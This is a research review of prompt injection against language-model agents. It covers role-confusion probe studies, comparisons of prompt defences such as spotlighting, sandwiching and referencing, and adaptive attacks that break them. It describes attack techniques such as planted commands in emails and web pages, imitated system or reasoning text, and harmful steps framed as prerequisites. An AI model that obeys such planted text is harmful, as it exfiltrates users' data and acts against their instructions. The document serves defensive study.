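At every layer, a model holds a list of a few thousand numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes this list as its input. For each possible answer it multiplies the numbers by a set of weights and adds them up, and it then turns the totals into probabilities:

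$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'})}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $r$ is a role such as user or tool, and $w_r$ and $b_r$ are the weights and offset the probe learns for that role. The probe is separate from the model and doesn't change it. Because the probe is so limited, if it succeeds on new examples, the hidden state must contain the information in a fairly simple form.

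Ye and colleagues trained the probe on ordinary web text rather than real conversations, because a user's message has a user label but also sounds like a request, and a probe could learn either cue. For each model, they took 250 passages and made five copies of each, every copy wrapped in a different label: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. (Reasoning is the private working that some models write before they answer.) The copies differed only in the label, so the probe could learn only the label's effect. The researchers trained the probe on the hidden states of the passage and left out those of the label tokens. Where a model's format would have put some roles later in the text than others, they added random filler to even out the positions.

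The probe gives every token a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call these probabilities "Userness", "Toolness" and so on; they appear below as the user score, tool score and so on. The researchers accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

### Writing style outweighs the label

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. With the correct labels in place, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. Ye and colleagues then removed all the labels. The reasoning text still scored 83%, although a probe that had learned only the effect of labels should have found nothing. When they put the entire conversation under a user label, the reasoning text scored 85%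 as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

They concluded that the model does not represent "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" separately. The label and the style both shift the hidden state in the same direction, and the style shifts it more.

One conversation with one model is weak evidence, so they repeated the test with 200 conversations and four models. This time they compared user-written text under a user label with the same text under a tool label. The mislabeled text is roughly like a web page containing a command that sounds like a user's.

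| Model | User score under user label | User score under tool label | Tool score under tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Style affects the scores far more than labels do. Switching the label from user to tool lowers the user score by 3 to 12 points, but if the label determined the score, the user score in the third column would be close to zero. Text in the style of the model's own answers was even less affected, and still scored 85% to 98% as assistant text under the tool label. In these experiments the tool label covered a whole conversation, whereas in a real attack the planted command usually sits within a page of ordinary text.

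Ye and colleagues call the underlying failure "role confusion", in which untrusted text that resembles a role gains that role's authority. It can also happen without an attacker. In an online write-up, they describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and in later turns acts on it as if the user had sent it.

### A thousand attempts on a web-browsing agent

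To test whether the scores were connected to behaviour, Ye and colleagues had an agent running on gpt-oss-20b summarise Wikipedia articles, each containing a planted command to upload a file of secrets. The command was always the same, but they framed it in 212 ways. Some framings identified the speaker in plain words, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and some contained no hint of a role.

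They ran 1,000 trials and measured the user score of the command alone, before the agent had written anything. The attack succeeded in 2% of the trials with the lowest user scores, and the success rate rose almost steadily to 70% in those with the highest.

Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. Ye and colleagues found that the user score still predicted success in a regression that controlled for the declared role, so the relationship was not simply due to these framings making better attacks. An increase of 10 percentage points in the score raised the odds of success by about 80%. Among framings that declared the same role, small differences in formatting were also associated with differences in both the score and the success rate.

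### The start of the context reads as the system prompt

System prompts are a special case because they nearly always come first. During training, a model could learn to recognize the system prompt by its position alone, without using the label.

Wang and colleagues found this shortcut in models they trained. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the system message set a task and the user message was material for that task, even when worded as a request. They then tested the model as a password checker, with user messages that tried to get around the check. At first the model relied partly on the type of task, so it would carry out a request to check grammar in either message. Adding examples with the two messages' contents swapped largely fixed this, and the model then resisted 72% to 96% of attempts, depending on the kind of attack.

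But the fix worked less well when the key instruction was not at the start. When Wang and colleagues put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the key instruction, performance on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm when they came after it. To check whether distance or meaning was responsible, they replaced the sentences with empty tokens. In a separate test, they kept the text the same and changed only the position numbers that the model receives with its tokens. In both cases, the model followed the key instruction less as its position moved further from the start.

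Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, without any training of their own. They removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted the model's standard system prompt, correctly labelled, at the hundredth token. The system score was close to 100% for the unlabelled text at the very beginning and fell almost continuously from there. The real system prompt scored about 5%, much like the unlabelled text just before it, although the score should have jumped at that point if the label counted. Even when the system prompt was in its usual place, the score dropped quickly as the text went on.

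This layout is unusual, since a model would rarely encounter a system prompt after a hundred tokens of unlabelled text, and Ye and colleagues tested only one model. However, the scores also predicted behaviour in a more ordinary setting. On 160 of Geng's prompts, the ratio of system score to user score predicted, with an AUC of 0.74, whether the user's constraint would win. This means that a randomly chosen conflict won by the user had a 74% chance of being ranked as riskier than one won by the system message. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and prompt length alone gave 0.59.

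For prompt anchoring, these results suggest that the most important instruction should come at the very start of the system prompt, before any general description of the assistant. They also suggest that a system label alone does not give a reminder later in the session the same authority as the system prompt.

A late reminder may still work, though. In Geng's conflicts, the user's later message often won, and in the résumé experiments the warnings worked best directly before and after the résumé, with the lowest attack rate in a user message. A plausible explanation is that late instructions have influence because they are recent and specific, even if they don't register as system text. Unfortunately, an attacker's text can also be recent and specific, so a reminder would compete with it on fairly equal terms. (Any loss of attention to the system prompt over many turns would come on top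 of this, and the probes did not measure it.)

### Does the role signal cause the failure?

Ye and colleagues call role confusion a cause of successful attacks, but their experiments tested this by changing the text. A framing that raises the user score might also make the command more persuasive in some other way, and a regression on the declared role can't rule that out. Changing the hidden state while keeping the text fixed is a more direct test.

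In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained a probe to distinguish commands that a user wanted carried out from the same commands inside a note that the user wanted summarised. The probe reached an AUC of 0.92, even when they reversed the training data's link between quotation marks and role. So a model can represent the difference between an instruction and data quite clearly. The cue was the wording of the user's request, not a role label, so this finding is compatible with the results on style. But it suggests that the claim by Ye and colleagues that "the boundary does not exist in latent space" is too strong as a general statement about instructions and data.

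Yu and colleagues then took pairs of requests that needed different tools, such as a weather service and a calculator. In the hidden state for one request, they replaced the component along the direction that separates instructions from data with the same component from the other request. Between layers 8 and 16, this never changed the model's choice of tool. Between layers 18 and 22, it changed 82% to 98% of choices. A probe can therefore detect a distinction at a depth where editing it does not affect the model's choice.

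Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so the swapped component must also carry information about which tool to use, which weakens the experiment as evidence about roles. In a separate, more relevant test with attacks, reducing the same component lowered attack success from 46% to 26% and left performance on ordinary tasks unchanged, so the role signal does seem to have some causal influence in that model.

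*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) shifted hidden states along the axis between user and tool in two of the models that Ye and colleagues had probed. This changed how often attacks succeeded in gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-30B. User-style text under a tool label still gets a user score of 76% in Qwen3-30B, but whether the model obeys that text seems to depend on something else. All 1,000 agent trials used gpt-oss-20b, so the rise from 2% to 70% may be partly specific to that model.

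*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) rebuilt these probes for newer Qwen and Gemma models and used the system score of untrusted text to detect injection. In these exploratory tests, AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, which is better than guessing but too low for a detector to rely on this score alone.

Ye and colleagues probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Their method also needs a model in which a linear probe can separate the roles. They note that gpt-oss-20b separates all of them unusually well, so the most detailed results come from the model that suits the method best. Outside researchers can't normally run the probes on closed commercial models, because they have no access to the hidden states. Some indirect evidence comes from an attack that Ye and colleagues designed to imitate a model's private reasoning, which succeeded about 60% of the time on six OpenAI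 models in late 2025. They say the leading closed models now mostly resist it, apparently by treating reasoning-like text as suspect rather than by tracking where it came from.

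## Marking untrusted text and repeating the task

A developer who uses a model through an online service can't retrain it or read its hidden states, but can change the text it receives. The application can mark untrusted text so that it looks different from the rest, or it can warn the model and repeat the task. Marking may work better than a tool label alone because it changes how the passage itself looks, and the role probes responded more to style than to labels.

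### Spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues tested three versions of Microsoft's technique in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In each, the application transforms the document and uses the system prompt to explain the transformation and tell the model not to obey anything in the transformed text.

The tests used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation on the same attack, which told the model to drop its task and return a single keyword. The models were text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, all now several years old. An attack counted as successful only if it took over the whole answer. If the model summarised the document and mentioned the odd instruction, the attack counted as a failure.

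**Delimiting** puts a marker before and after the document. Dana's email would appear between two symbols, and the system prompt would tell the model not to obey anything between them. This adds only a few tokens. On GPT-3.5, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time. The rule alone hardly changed that rate, but the rule and the delimiters together cut it by about half. However, an attacker who learns which symbols the application uses can include them in the email, so that the rest of the email appears to be outside the marked block. For this reason, Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting.

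**Datamarking** replaces every space in the untrusted text with a chosen character, so the end of Dana's email might read "reply^with^the^word^confirmed". This marks the text's origin at every word instead of only at the two ends. On GPT-3.5, datamarking cut the attack success rate from about 50% to 3.1% when the task was to summarise. When the task was to answer questions about the document, the rate fell to 8.0% on GPT-3.5 and 1.0% on GPT-4. On text-davinci-003, it was zero for both tasks. Marking did not reduce GPT-3.5's scores on four standard language benchmarks.

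The mark can leak too, so Hines and colleagues recommend a new random one for every call. If it has $k$ characters drawn from a set of $N$, an attacker's chance of guessing it is

$$\frac{1}{N^k}$$

A mark of five characters drawn from a set of 30 is hard to forge, because an attacker has about a one in 24 million chance of guessing it. A further recommendation is to insert the marks at random positions, since text without spaces would otherwise go unmarked. But an attacker may not need to forge the mark, because the planted text carries the same marks as the rest of the document, which the model still has to read and use. *PARSE* (2026), a paper on agents for professional work, points out that when planted text imitates the document's own content, spotlighting does not help the model tell the two apart.

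**Encoding** converts the whole text into another form, such as Base64, which uses 64 letters, digits and symbols and turns "kitchen" into "a2l0Y2hlbg==". A capable model can decode this, and a command in this form looks nothing like the developer's instructions. With encoding, attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded 0.0% of the time in summarising and 1.8% in question answering. However, GPT-3.5 made decoding mistakes and did much worse on the benchmarks, while GPT-4 did about as well as before on most of them. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest.

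Microsoft offers developers the base64 version as an option that is off by default. According to its documentation, encoding increases the number of tokens and can push a large document over the input limit. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding in its answer, even though nobody asked about it.

It isn't clear why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues suggest that it may push the marked tokens into a different region of the model's internal representation, which would fit the probe results on style, but they did not measure this. They also compare it to early telephone networks, which sent control signals down the same wire as people's voices. Spotlighting resembles an early fix, in which engineers moved the signals to other frequencies. This prevented accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to imitate the tones and made free calls. Later networks gave the control signals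 a separate channel.

### Asking the model which instruction it is carrying out

Spotlighting is meant to stop the model from following planted instructions. In *Robustness via Referencing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead let the model follow them, and they then delete its responses to those instructions.

The application puts the user's request on line 1, splits the document that follows into lines of at most 32 words, and tags each line with its number. The system prompt asks the model to list every instruction it finds and, for each one, to give the tag, repeat the instruction and answer it. A program then keeps only the answer tagged as line 1. In the email example, Priya's request would be line 1 and Dana's message would start on line 2. If the model answered Dana's request with "confirmed", that answer would carry a later tag, and the program would remove it before Priya saw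 the output.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 900 questions with retrieved passages in which they had planted phishing, advertising and propaganda. The highest success rate for five kinds of static attack on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters was 4.0%. The lowest rate for any other prompt-based defence in the comparison was 19.7%. On three larger open models, with 70 to 405 billion parameters, the highest rate was 2.8%, and on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the rates ranged from 0.2% to 1.9%. When there was no attack, the small models answered slightly more questions correctly with the defence than without it, but their accuracy at classifying sentiment fell by 1.5 points on average.

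The method depends on the model following the format. Chen and colleagues had to put two worked examples in the prompt. Without them, Qwen2-7B's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 78% to 33%, mainly because the program deleted correct answers. One example shows a planted command under its own tag, so the model has already seen a case much like those in the test.

An attacker who knew the tag for line 1 could ask the model to put it on the planted answer. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried picking the tag at random for each call, and attack success rates stayed below 1%. This shows that random tags don't weaken the defence against the same static attacks. But none of those attacks tried to copy a tag, so the test doesn't measure how well random tags stop an attacker who targets the tags.

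Deleting an answer also can't undo an action, such as a reply the assistant might send Dana while working through her email. To prevent that, the application would have to check the tag before it ran each tool, but these experiments involved only written answers. The filter would probably also miss an instruction that changes the answer to line 1 itself, such as a hidden request for a higher review score.

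### Warnings before the document and the task after it

Prompt anchoring leaves the document unchanged. The application might add a warning before Dana's email that the message could contain requests and that the model should not act on them. Sandwiching repeats the task after the email, in this case to summarise the message in two sentences. For agents, *RAISED* (2026) describes sandwiching as restating the task in a new user message after every tool response. If the task is 100 tokens long and the agent opens 50 emails one at a time, this adds 5,000 tokens to the context.

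Some of the same researchers had earlier compared five existing defences in *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024). They used 208 samples from AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, and planted an unrelated request, such as a simple sum, in the material for each task. An attack succeeded if the answer to the planted request appeared anywhere in the response, even alongside a good answer to the real task.

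There were five kinds of static attack: the bare request, a command to ignore earlier instructions, special characters that imitate a deletion or a break, a fake answer that makes the task look finished, and a combination. The table shows the average attack success rate across the five, in per cent.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 90 | 70 |
| Delimiters | 57 | 81 | 63 |
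| Datamarking | 54 | 86 | 55 |
| Warning before the document | 30 | 91 | 42 |
| Warning and repeated task before the document | 36 | 88 | 50 |
| Sandwiching | 30 | 45 | 29 |

Sandwiching did best on average, mostly because it was the only defence that made much difference on Qwen2. It also had the lowest average on GPT-4o, at 20%, compared with 35% to 77% for the others. On GPT-3.5, the plain warning did slightly better, at 14% compared with 17% for sandwiching.

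In a larger test, Chen and colleagues planted the instructions in retrieved passages for 2,000 questions. Sandwiching lowered the attacks' average success rate, which ranged from 63% to 98% across models, to between 8% and 19%. It did not reduce accuracy on questions without an attack.

Datamarking did far worse in these tests than in Microsoft's own. Attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with the 3.1% and 8.0% that Hines and colleagues measured. The definition of success probably explains part of the gap, since Hines and colleagues did not count attacks that only added something to a proper answer. The attacks in these tests were also more varied, and Chen and colleagues' example prompt has a milder rule about the marked text. Their delimiter example has no rule, which may be why delimiters helped so little.

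Chen and colleagues attribute sandwiching's lead to its position. It was the only one of the five defences to put its text at the end, after the planted instruction, where they think it may interfere with the attack. Sandwiching also outperformed the defence that repeats the task before the document, which supports this explanation, although the two defences are also worded differently. The résumé experiments are better evidence because the same warning worked better when it was close to the résumé.

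Position can't be the whole explanation, though. When Chen and colleagues deleted the original instruction and left only the copy at the end, the attacks' average success rate against sandwiching on Llama-3-8B rose from 30% to 49%. If only the last position mattered, removing the earlier copy should have made little difference.

Whether sandwiching works may also depend on what the attacker wants. It made almost no difference to LongPIBench's paper reviews, even when the model read only the abstract. The AlpacaFarm attacks planted an unrelated request, which competes with the task, but a model can follow a hidden request for a high score while still reviewing the paper as instructed. Repeating "review this paper" doesn't contradict that request. The same would apply to a planted email containing an instruction to describe the email as urgent in the assistant's summary.

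The 2024 paper's own proposals extend sandwiching with techniques borrowed from attacks. The most effective one always adds an invented exchange after the document, even if there has been no attack, in which the assistant reports an injection and the user confirms the original task. This uses the model's susceptibility to text that imitates a conversation to keep it on the developer's task. Average attack success rates fell to between 5% and 7% on the three small models.

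Hines and colleagues also tried adding examples of planted commands and good responses to the instructions. This cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 to below 5%, but they had little confidence in the result. The examples and the test documents drew on the same knowledge of typical attacks, so the model may have learned to recognise the test. The same concern applies, at least partly, to the worked examples in the referencing method.

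### Combining the methods in an email assistant

A developer can use both kinds of defence at once. For Priya's request, the application could datamark Dana's email, explain the marks in the system prompt and restate the task at the end. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for an industry standard, gives a similar example. An application puts tags around each user message and tool response and adds a block of security instructions, and the assistant finds a planted command in one of 1,337 emails and leaves it out of its weekly report. This is only an illustration, and the paper reports no measurements.

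Their example also shows how hard it is to word the rule. They put the user's request inside the tags for external content and then tell the model to treat all external content and instructions as untrusted. Read literally, that rule covers the request to review the emails.

A strict rule also interferes when Priya wants the assistant to act on Dana's message. The developer can allow exceptions when the user asks for them, but the model then has to judge what Priya has permitted, and an attacker can try to make a planted request look like something she permitted.

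### INFUSE: the two approaches compared on agents

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on agents that do software work. Each agent runs one command at a time on an isolated computer and reads the output. The attacks appear in material the agent encounters as it works, such as files, settings and terminal output, and are meant to do things like expose passwords or give an outsider access. Across 19 undefended models, 19.6% of attacks succeeded.

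The comparison of defences used a selection of 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. The five models were GPT-4o mini, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-4B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The table shows the mean attack success rate in per cent.

| Defence | What the application does | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Passes on each output unchanged | 58.2 |
| Instructional hardening | Puts the task in brackets, tells the model to follow only that, and adds a reminder after every output | 14.3 |
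| Delimiter isolation | Wraps every output in markers that name its source, with a sentence against following untrusted instructions | 25.7 |
| Rewriting | Has the agent's own model paraphrase the output as neutral facts | 41.9 |
| Qwen Guard | Has a separate safety model check each output and block anything it flags | 43.8 |
| Llama Guard | Does the same with a different safety model | 44.0 |

Hardening worked best on average, and with it only 1.4% of attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded. Delimiters helped on all five models. Rewriting made attacks slightly more successful on GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B.

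Rewriting could also damage an email summary, because a model instructed to remove commands and instruction-like language might remove Dana's request for a confirmation, which Priya needs to know about. *PARSE* similarly objects that paraphrasing rewrites legitimate statements of authority along with planted ones.

The effect on ordinary work varied widely between models. Hardening raised the share of tasks completed under attack by 42.4 percentage points on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 8.6 on GPT-4o mini, but lowered it by 16.9 on Gemma-3-12B. The increases probably came from agents staying on tasks they would otherwise have been diverted from. Delimiters lowered the share by 18.3 points on Gemma and 3.6 on GPT-4o mini. A developer would therefore have to measure both security and utility on the model in use.

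The two defences overlap too much for the table to establish that anchoring works better than segmentation. Hardening marks the trusted task with brackets, which is a form of segmentation, and delimiter isolation adds an instruction after every output, which is anchoring. No version used the markers without the added instruction, or the reminder without the brackets. The results support giving an agent a rule at every step, as both of the more successful defences do, but they can't show how much the repetition contributes.

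The comparison is also incomplete, because Nguyen and colleagues ran hardening, delimiters and rewriting on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five models. In the full benchmark, attacks succeed less often on the three missing tasks than on the other seven. For most of the models, omitting these tasks probably makes the prompt defences look slightly worse than they are, relative to both no defence and the safety models.

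GPT-4o mini judged whether each attack had succeeded. When checked against human judgements, it missed 24 of 60 runs that people considered compromised. That sample was chosen to include many difficult cases, so the error rate may be lower overall, but the attack success rates in the table could well be too low.

An agent that completes the user's task has not necessarily resisted the attack. In the undefended tests, GPT-5 completed the task in 94.3% of attacked runs, yet 26.3% of the attacks on it succeeded. It often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step and carried it out along with the requested work. Reminding the agent of its task may work less well against this kind of attack than against one that tries to replace the task.

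### What fixed attacks can and can't establish

All these results come from attacks that were not revised against the particular defence. Such tests are good at revealing failure, because delimiters that let through text someone wrote without knowing about them will not stop a more determined attacker. The 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues also tested automated attacks that use a model's internals, and sandwiching let through 19% of one kind and 39% of another.

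A low success rate is weaker evidence, because it applies only to attacks like those tested, such as the keyword requests in Microsoft's test. An attacker who can study the defence and keep revising the text can defeat most prompt-based defences. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* therefore treats delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

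Fixed attacks allow a fair comparison between defences if every defence faces the same ones, but the ranking can still depend on the attack. On Llama-3-8B, datamarking lowered the success rate of the bare request from 46% with no defence to 28%, a larger drop than delimiters produced. But it raised the success rate of the fake answer from 65% with no defence to 76%.

The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues repeated attacks that had succeeded on their simple agent, using the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 succeeded again. Some drop was likely anyway, because they had picked only attacks that had worked before and results vary between runs, but a success rate measured on one agent is still a poor guide to the rate on another.

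Attack success rates also can't distinguish a model that treats planted text as information from one that skips it. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates the two. In one item, the task is to list the universities in a document, and the planted text asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the planted text answers "California". A model that treats the question as part of the document adds Stanford to the list, while a model that skips it leaves Stanford out.

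Without any added defence, Claude Opus 4.6 carried out only 14.8% of the planted instructions but left out the planted content 32.3% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B carried out 52.2% of the instructions and left out the content only 3.5% of the time. Leaving content out can be a serious fault in an email assistant, because ordinary emails often contain requests. If Priya's summary doesn't mention that Dana wants a reply, the assistant has resisted the instruction but failed at the task. Hermon and colleagues tested defences trained into the model, not ones applied through the prompt, so their results don't show how often a warning or a datamark makes a model leave content out.

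## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence

An attacker who wants to get past an email assistant's defences can try a message, see how the assistant responds and rewrite it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt in this way. Some of the defences were aimed at prompt injection and others at jailbreaks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

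They argue against fixed test sets because an attacker gets to choose the text. A security test should therefore measure how a defence holds up against the best attack anyone can find, but a fixed set only measures how it holds up against old ones. Developers have often used those old attacks to train a model or tune a prompt, which makes a good score even less informative. Some researchers run automated attacks, but these are usually general-purpose, use little compute and aren't adapted to the defence.

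Research on image classifiers had the same problem. For years, researchers published defences against images altered to fool a classifier, and others regularly broke those defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are now tested less well than image-classifier defences were a decade ago. They also point out that a test can show a defence is broken but can't prove it is robust.

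### Four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, which use a model's internals; reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model through repeated attempts; evolutionary search, which varies the more promising texts; and attacks written by people. Gradient methods are still unreliable on text, and they were used on only one defence, which was designed to stop jailbreaks. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

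They distinguish three levels of attacker access: everything inside the model, only its output and the probabilities, or only its output. In all three cases they allow the attacker a large amount of computation, following a principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its design. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics chips can overcome in 24 hours is not secure in the way that good encryption is.

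Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats a tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. On Llama-3.3-70B, evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time even without information about the defence, and 95% of the time with it.

### Spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo

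AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, tests agents that use tools in settings such as an office workspace, a Slack chat and a travel service. Each scenario combines a legitimate task from the user with a harmful one that the attacker has planted in something the agent will read, and the software checks whether the agent carried out each one. Nasr and colleagues used 80 scenarios and counted an attack as successful if the agent did the harmful task, whether or not it also finished the user's task.

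The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The first number in each cell is for AgentDojo's fixed attack and the second is for evolutionary search, which could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 / 100 | 28 / 99 | 21 / 95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35 / 100 | 28 / 99 | 25 / 100 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5 / 96 | 1 / 99 | 4 / 99 |
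| GPT-5 Mini | 0 / 75 | 0 / 47 | 0 / 69 |

Nasr and colleagues summarise this as a rise from as low as 1% to above 95% for both defences. That is roughly right for the first three models, but the 1% comes from combining spotlighting with Meta SecAlign. Meta SecAlign's own training accounts for most of that low rate, since the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on it without spotlighting. On Gemini, spotlighting made almost no difference even to the fixed attack.

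GPT-5 Mini best illustrates why fixed tests mislead. With no added defence, it resisted the fixed attack in every scenario, but the search succeeded in three quarters of them.

GPT-5 Mini is the exception to the overall result, because spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on it from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, a 28-point difference is too large to attribute to chance, though the six-point difference for sandwiching could easily be chance. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompt-based defences offer no improvement over the undefended model, which is too strong for this case. They expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, which seems likely, but they did not test it.

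They also describe spotlighting as placing delimiters around text, the version that Hines and colleagues advise against, so the results are weaker evidence about datamarking and encoding. Those methods might also fail in the same way, because even when every word is marked, the model must still judge whether a planted step belongs to the task.

Neither defence did much harm to ordinary work, except that spotlighting lowered the share of legitimate tasks Llama completed from 57% to 39%.

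### A harmful step presented as part of the task

Many successful attacks presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to take before it could complete the user's request, rather than trying to replace that request. Nasr and colleagues argue that sandwiching fails here because repeating the request only further emphasizes the user's task, which the harmful action already appears to serve.

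A message in Priya's inbox might claim that the assistant must do something else before it can summarise the message. Repeating the instruction "summarise this message" does not rule out the extra step, and could even make it seem more necessary to the assistant. GPT-5 often made a similar mistake in the software tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

Reminding the assistant what it must not do might help more. Priya's developer has banned sending anything without her approval, and restating that ban would at least contradict any planted step that involves sending. The sandwiching test repeated only the user's request, so it did not measure how well a repeated ban would work against an adaptive attacker.

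### More than 500 people against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text to plant in AgentDojo scenarios and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. Nobody told them which defences, if any, were in place. They produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

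These counts don't show that sandwiching is the better defence, because the contest tested each defence on only one pair of tasks, and the pairs were different. The contest also rewarded the shortest successful text, so participants had a reason to keep trimming an attack that already worked. Many of the 265 attacks may therefore be versions of the same few ideas.

The share of submissions that succeeded is just as hard to interpret. With spotlighting, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. Spotlighting probably did not make Gemini that much easier to attack. Participants chose how often to submit and what to try, so the submissions with and without the defence are not really comparable.

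People as a group still did better than the automated search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, one beat the search, with 75%, and the other two did worse.

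### Trained defences and detectors

Like Meta SecAlign, StruQ trains the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. In every case tested, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning made the StruQ-defended model print a chosen word instead of an answer. Most of the attacking model's attempts imitated system-level instructions, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer a text's role more from its style than from its label.

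AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, and evolutionary search raised this to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection against new ones. Training gave lasting protection only when researchers generated new attacks against the model as it learned.

Separate detectors did not do much better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them and only 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. But PIGuard also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many real notes.

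### Google's tests on Gemini

The AgentDojo search could tailor its text to one scenario, using the agent's responses. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant knows much less. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, assume an attacker who wants Gemini to send out a user's private information but doesn't know what that information is, and may not know exactly what the user will ask. The attacker therefore looks for a single text $x$ that works as often as possible across many users:

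$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[A(M(u,d,x))\big]$$

Here $u$ is the user's request, $d$ is the private data, and $M(u,d,x)$ is what the model produces after reading all three. $A$ equals 1 if the output contains a tool call that would send the data to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over users. An attacker can't calculate this average, because they don't know other people's requests and secrets, but they can practise on invented conversations and secrets and hope that the result carries over to real users.

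The Google DeepMind team tested spotlighting, paraphrasing and several classifiers against fixed attacks, and also tested defences against adaptive attacks. They found that small changes to an attack could get it past many defences that had done well on the fixed set. So the weakness of fixed tests does not appear only when the attacker can tailor a text to one known victim.

Shi and colleagues are more positive about training than Nasr and colleagues. They report that training Gemini on attacks made it harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, though they don't consider this sufficient by itself. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more secure. They tested only the model, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

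### What developers report about recent models

Developers now publish injection results for some of their own models, and the number of attempts allowed can greatly change the success rate. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

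If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 86% after ten attempts. It was still below 80% after 200, which suggests that the scenarios differed a great deal, with attacks succeeding quickly in some and repeatedly failing in others. The type of work also mattered, since 200 attempts on the same model in a restricted coding environment produced no successes.

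Later models have done better. The Decoder reported the following attack success rates after 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

| Model | Attack success after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) quotes a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Fable 5, down from 2.09% on Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a further improvement on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic has since released version 5.2 of both models.

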